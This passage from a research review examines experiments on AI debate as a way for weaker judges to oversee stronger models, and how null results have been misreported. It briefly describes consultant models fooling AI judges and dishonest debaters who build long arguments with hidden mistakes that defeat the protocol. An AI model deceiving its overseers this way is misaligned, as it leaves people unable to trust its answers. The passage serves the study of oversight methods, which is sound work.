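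Pairing contributed to this precision. For the largest pair of models on the programming problems, it reduced the number of problems needed by more than a third. But with only 120 logic puzzles, the intervals were 16 to 20 points wide, no narrower than in a small human study.

These intervals account for variation in the choice of problems but not in the choice of judge or instructions. On the programming problems, the largest pair's gain was 14.0 points, with an interval of 10.5 to 17.8. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, the gain fell to 7.3 points. When they kept the original instructions and used a stronger judge, it fell to 3.3. In both cases the gain fell because consultancy scores rose while debate scores hardly changed. Both new estimates are well outside the original interval, although the debaters' answers and arguments were the same.

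Changing the models and tasks can reverse the result. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one, using other models and partly different tasks. Several of those differences were also highly significant. A random-effects pool of the two sets of results would need a large T, and a laboratory could learn little from it about any particular model.

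Khan and colleagues' results are direct evidence that AI judges are a poor guide to human ones. They gave both kinds of judge questions from the same hidden stories, with the same model as the expert. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points for people and 22 for the AI judge, mainly because a lone consultant fooled the AI much more often.

Judges with similar average accuracy can also reach different verdicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right in 70.1% of debates and GPT-4o in 69.8%, but they gave the same verdict in only 67.9%. Two judges with these accuracies would agree 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated. After consultancy, agreement was 52.2%, barely above 50%. AI judges can also make mistakes that few people would. In an example from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input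 was zero, but the judge rejected the objection by citing a special case that did not exist in the code.

Researchers can combine a few human verdicts with many cheap AI ones without bias by using the AI verdicts to adjust for how hard the sampled questions happen to be. The reduction in human debates needed depends on how well the two kinds of verdict correlate. The agreement rate for debates implies a correlation of about 0.24 between a person being right and GPT-4o being right, so even unlimited AI verdicts would reduce the number of human debates needed by only about 6%. AI judges are more useful before a human study begins, when a team can use them to discard questions that are too easy and to check whether its debaters can argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

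## How authors and readers have misread null results, and how to report one

Most people who hear that debate "doesn't help" rely on a title, an abstract or another researcher's summary, and few work out the confidence interval behind the finding. In research on debate, these descriptions have often been stronger than the data justify, and occasionally weaker.

### The 2022 titles and their caveats

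The titles of Parrish and colleagues' two 2022 papers state flatly, in the present tense, that single-turn debate "does not help" people answer hard reading-comprehension questions and that two-turn debate "doesn't" either. In the text of the single-turn paper, they wrote more cautiously that the negative result might be specific to their task and was not strong evidence against debate in general.

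The title of the single-turn debate paper is fair if "debate" means written arguments alone, because the data rule out a 5-point gain from adding arguments to quotations. But debaters normally supply quotations too, and arguments and quotations together raised accuracy by about 3.4 points over the story alone, which readers would not guess from the title.

In the abstract of the two-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions. At the end of the paper, they added that it might still help elsewhere, for instance with highly technical tasks. The conclusion in the abstract was the group's broadest, but the evidence for it was their weakest, because this was the smaller study, with 16 judges, and could easily have missed a gain of 5 points.

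They also read two non-significant differences in two ways. They called debate "potentially harmful" under the original bonuses but wrote that the arguments had no effect under the stricter ones, and the data don't establish either claim.

In their 2023 study, Michael and colleagues wrote in the introduction that they found "no difference" with GPT-4, and in the results that they did not detect a significant one. The wording in the results is accurate, but people who read only the introduction will see just "no difference". Carro and colleagues made the opposite error when they wrote that debate's benefit transfers to related questions, although they reported a p-value of 1.0.

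### What alignment researchers made of the first null result

Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University ran the single-turn study, announced it on a forum for AI alignment researchers in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022). He wrote that the group wanted people to answer hard questions about a 5,000-word story without spending the 20 minutes needed to read it. He reported that judges did equally badly with and without the arguments, though the quotations helped a bit. He took this as very slight evidence that debate is hard to use in practice, and told readers not to change their minds unless they cared about this exact application.

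Bowman described the study's scope well, because he distinguished the result on this task from the prospects of debate in general. But he gave no interval, so forum readers could not tell how precise the study was on the narrow question.

Beth Barnes replied that she had run debates about a short story and did not expect debate to work reliably on such questions. Her debaters often could not explain why they thought a passage implied something, and the evidence was sometimes spread over many individually weak quotations. She guessed that the NYU study's problem was instead too little depth. Another commenter asked whether a question with good arguments for two answers was a bad question. Bowman answered that people with unlimited time got about 90% of the questions right.

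Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, was glad that a negative result had been published. He strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, and wrote that if they failed, he would significantly change his views about debate or about human reasoning. Naming a result that would count against one's own view is unusual and useful. But Christiano also thought the debates might have to get quite complicated, and he did not say how many turns they would need or what accuracy would count as success. So when the two-turn study found no benefit, it was unclear whether his prediction had failed.

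Bowman then posted an update saying that the group was "still broadly optimistic about debate", but not on this task or with such tight limits on time and discussion. It was now looking for other settings, using an approach meant to quickly rule out those that didn't work.

The optimism was reasonable, since one study was narrow and the other inconclusive, but giving up on the task was harder to justify. If the two-turn judges' measured gains had a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points, a study with 13 judges would miss a true gain of 5 points roughly 60% to 80% of the time. A team that drops settings after experiments this small will discard many in which debate works. The group returned to the same collection of stories in 2023, this time hiding them from the judges, and measured a 10-point gain for debate over consultancy.

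Bowman had also said he wanted to know whether debate fails gracefully, meaning that every debate ends in either a correct answer or a draw. In the two-turn data, under the stricter bonuses, judges who read the arguments and rebuttals chose the wrong answer 13.3% of the time and abstained 22.0% of the time, so 38% of their failures were wrong answers. For judges who saw only the quotations, the figure was 41%. By this standard the debates did not fail gracefully, and they did hardly any better than quotations alone.

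### The "de-facto negative result" of 2023

In an online discussion, one reader made the opposite complaint about the positive study, calling its 84% and 74% a "de-facto negative result" that academics were bound to present as promising. After looking at the data, the reader objected that the error bars seemed too wide, that only one comparison among the four conditions was significant, and that its p-value of 0.04 might not survive a correction for multiple tests. Someone else pointed out that members of the same group had already published two papers with plainly negative titles, so they were evidently willing to report failure.

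Checking whether error bars overlap is a poor way to judge significance. The 95% interval for accuracy is about 79% to 90% for debate and 65% to 83% for consultancy. These intervals overlap, but the difference is significant, though only just, because the standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

The complaint about multiple tests is stronger. Four conditions give six possible pairs, and a simple correction for six tests would raise the p-value to about 0.25. Julian Michael, the lead author, replied that the human comparison was the primary one and that the team had made no correction. This is a good answer if the team recorded its choice of primary comparison before seeing the data.

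Still, a barely significant gain, with an interval from 0 to 21 points, is weak evidence that debate helps, so "negative" is the wrong word for it.

Michael also gave reasons why an experiment like this could miss a real benefit. Human debates are slow to collect, so samples stay small. The debaters' only advantage was having read a story that takes half an hour to read. And a persistent judge can get a lot out of a lone consultant, which makes consultancy hard to beat. (Kenton and colleagues think it is too easy to beat.)

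A null result from one small study is weak evidence that debate doesn't help. If debate added 10 points, a study of this size would miss the gain 53% of the time. If debate added nothing, 95% of such studies would find no significant difference. A null result is therefore only 1.8 times as likely if debate added nothing as if it added 10 points. But five null results in a row would be about 19 times as likely, so small samples are a poor explanation for repeated null results.

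Michael's other reasons are harder to test because they predict that the true gain in this experiment is small. If a much larger study confirmed that, a supporter of debate could always ask for another with a bigger gap in expertise. The skeptical reader's position has the same weakness, because anyone who assumes that academics will present any result favorably can dismiss any success.

Both sides could fix this by saying beforehand what result would change their minds. A supporter might agree to stop recommending debate for hidden-story questions if a study with skilled debaters and 850 independent judgments per condition ruled out a 5-point gain. A skeptic might name a gain that would convince them if it were repeated with new judges.

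### How later work describes the 2022 studies

| Later work | Description of the earlier null results | Scope that the description keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debate did not significantly improve accuracy | Number of turns, limited interaction, judges' access to the story |
| Khan and colleagues | Cited as tests of debate, with no result given | Human debaters |
| Kenton and colleagues | Debates "failed to significantly improve judge accuracy" | Dataset, number of turns, human debaters and judges |
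| *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | "Negative results" | Human debaters and judges |
| Carro and colleagues | Short debates "fail to improve judge accuracy" | Dataset, length, and an unclear phrase about access to information |
| Elasky and colleagues | "Null effects" in some settings | Judges from whom no information is hidden |

None of these descriptions includes an interval, understandably, since the 2022 papers gave none for the effect of the arguments. Kenton and colleagues' sentence is among the more accurate because it keeps the word "significantly" and names the dataset. Carro and colleagues' phrase "without full information access" could mislead, because judges in 2022 could consult the story, while those in the successful 2023 study could not see it at all.

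"Negative results" is the least precise description because it covers both the two reading-comprehension studies and some earlier debates, mostly about physics, in which dishonest debaters built long arguments containing a mistake that neither side could locate. Those debates revealed a way to defeat the protocol but did not measure a difference in accuracy, so treating all three as the same kind of failure hides what went wrong in each.

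The phrase "null effects" has a different problem, because Elasky and colleagues also use it for two of their own comparisons, whose intervals exclude a 5-point gain. It therefore describes both a well-measured absence of benefit and an inconclusive study.

In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the NYU team reviewed the evidence and argued that people should use debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough. He described the positive human result and mentioned disappointing results from Google DeepMind on other tasks, but left out his own group's two null results from 2022 and the one for GPT-4. He also gave no intervals. A short talk has to omit a lot, but of the group's own results, the audience heard only the positive one.

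Later researchers have also overstated null results. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether or not human judges could question the debaters, and concluded that interaction "does not improve accuracy". If their roughly 490 debates were split evenly, the confidence interval for the difference extends almost 6 percentage points either side of zero, even assuming the judgments were independent. Accuracy was 88%, so a gain of that size would remove nearly half of the errors.

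### How common the mistake is

Researchers in other fields also misread null results. According to Ciapponi and colleagues, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane reported in 2019 that researchers had wrongly interpreted non-significance as no effect in 402 of 791 articles (51%) from five journals.

Murphy and colleagues examined 599 articles from ten journals and put the rate in psychology at 76% to 85%. They estimated that only 4% to 8% of such articles discussed the possibility that the effect existed but the study had missed it. None of the 599 stated a smallest effect of interest. Three earlier psychology surveys found lower error rates, of 38%, 63% and 72%, partly because their rules were more lenient. Murphy and colleagues may have overestimated the rate. They counted even "the groups were similar" as a mistake, and when an article contained several statements, they chose the one that seemed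 most revealing, which was often a mistaken one.

Papers also tend to state null results more strongly in the abstract and title than in the results section. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, studied 283 articles with non-significant results. They found "no effect" wording in 41% of results sections, 64% of abstracts and 84% of titles that mentioned such a result (37 of 44). The 2022 debate papers fit this pattern.

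Farrar and colleagues add, in the authors' defense, that a scientist who writes "there was no difference (p > 0.05)" may mean only that the difference was not significant, and that colleagues may understand it that way. This defense is weaker for a title, which has no p-value beside it.

In medical journals, authors often misread null results even when they report a confidence interval. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals found that misinterpretation … was common*, reviewed 50 trials with non-significant main results. Of the 50 abstracts, 48 gave a confidence interval, but in 28 the trial authors concluded that the treatments did not differ, and in 19 they stressed only that the result was not significant. They justified their conclusion in only four trials, for example by pointing out which effects the interval excluded.

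One of their examples is a placebo-controlled trial of a procedure that widens narrowed heart arteries, in 230 people with chest pain. The procedure added 16.6 seconds to the time patients could exercise, with an interval from −8.9 to +42.0 seconds. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which lies inside that interval, but they still wrote that the procedure did no better than placebo.

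### Reporting a null result

A useful report of a null result from human judges needs six things:

1. Name the comparison condition and state what the judges could see in each condition.
2. Give the smallest gain of interest, the reason for it, and whether the team chose it before seeing the data.
3. Give the measured gain in percentage points with its confidence interval, and the number of correct and total judgments in each condition.
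4. Give the number of judges, questions and source texts, and explain how the interval allows for clustering. If it assumes independent judgments, show how much wider it would be with a design effect of 2.
5. State which gains the interval excludes and which it leaves open, even if the second list is embarrassing.
6. Limit the conclusion to the judges, task, debaters and time limits in the study. Offer explanations such as weak debaters or too few turns as hypotheses, and say what result would count against them.

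The title should be no broader than the sixth item allows. For the single-turn study, *Written Arguments Add Little to Quotations in 90-Second Reading Comprehension* would have been accurate and still readable.

The sentence about GPT-4 in the introduction by Michael and colleagues is too strong: they "find no difference between debate and consultancy". A better version would be:

> With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were 2 points less accurate after debate (87 sessions) than after consultancy (76 sessions). The 95% interval, roughly adjusted for judges who took part in more than one session, runs from −19 to +15 points, so we cannot rule out a worthwhile gain of 5 points or a loss of the same size.

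The results section of the single-turn paper has the opposite fault. Parrish and colleagues wrote that the accuracies indicated "no clear effect of the arguments", which sounds as if the study had settled nothing. They could have written:

> Adding written arguments to quotations changed accuracy by about −2.7 points. Even with a design effect of 4, the 95% interval runs from −6.4 to +1.1 points. This rules out a 5-point gain for online workers who have 90 seconds to consult the story, but we did not test judges who cannot see it.

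### Checking a paper that gives no interval

If a paper gives the number of judgments, a reader can estimate the interval in a few seconds. When accuracy is near 80% and each condition has n independent judgments, the 95% interval for the gain extends about

111/√n

percentage points either side of the estimate. The 111 becomes 139 when accuracy is near 50% and 83 when it is near 90%. If the groups differ in size, using the smaller one is a cautious choice. For the GPT-4 comparison, with 76 sessions in the smaller group, this gives 12.7 points, against 12.5 from the full formula. A design effect of 2 makes the interval 1.4 times as wide. With fewer than about 20 judges, clustering could easily matter more than the number of sessions.

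Readers can also calculate the confidence interval from an exact p-value. The standard error is the measured gain divided by z, the number of standard errors from zero that corresponds to the p-value. For a gain of 4 points with p = 0.55, z is 0.6, so the standard error is 6.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +17.

Some papers report only the gain and the words "not significant". The 95% interval then includes zero, so if it is symmetric, it also includes twice the reported gain. A non-significant gain of 4 points, for example, doesn't rule out a gain of 8, and may not rule out much larger ones. If a paper reports neither the gain nor the counts, nobody can tell whether its null result is informative, and a reader should ask for the judgments before citing it as evidence that a protocol doesn't work.
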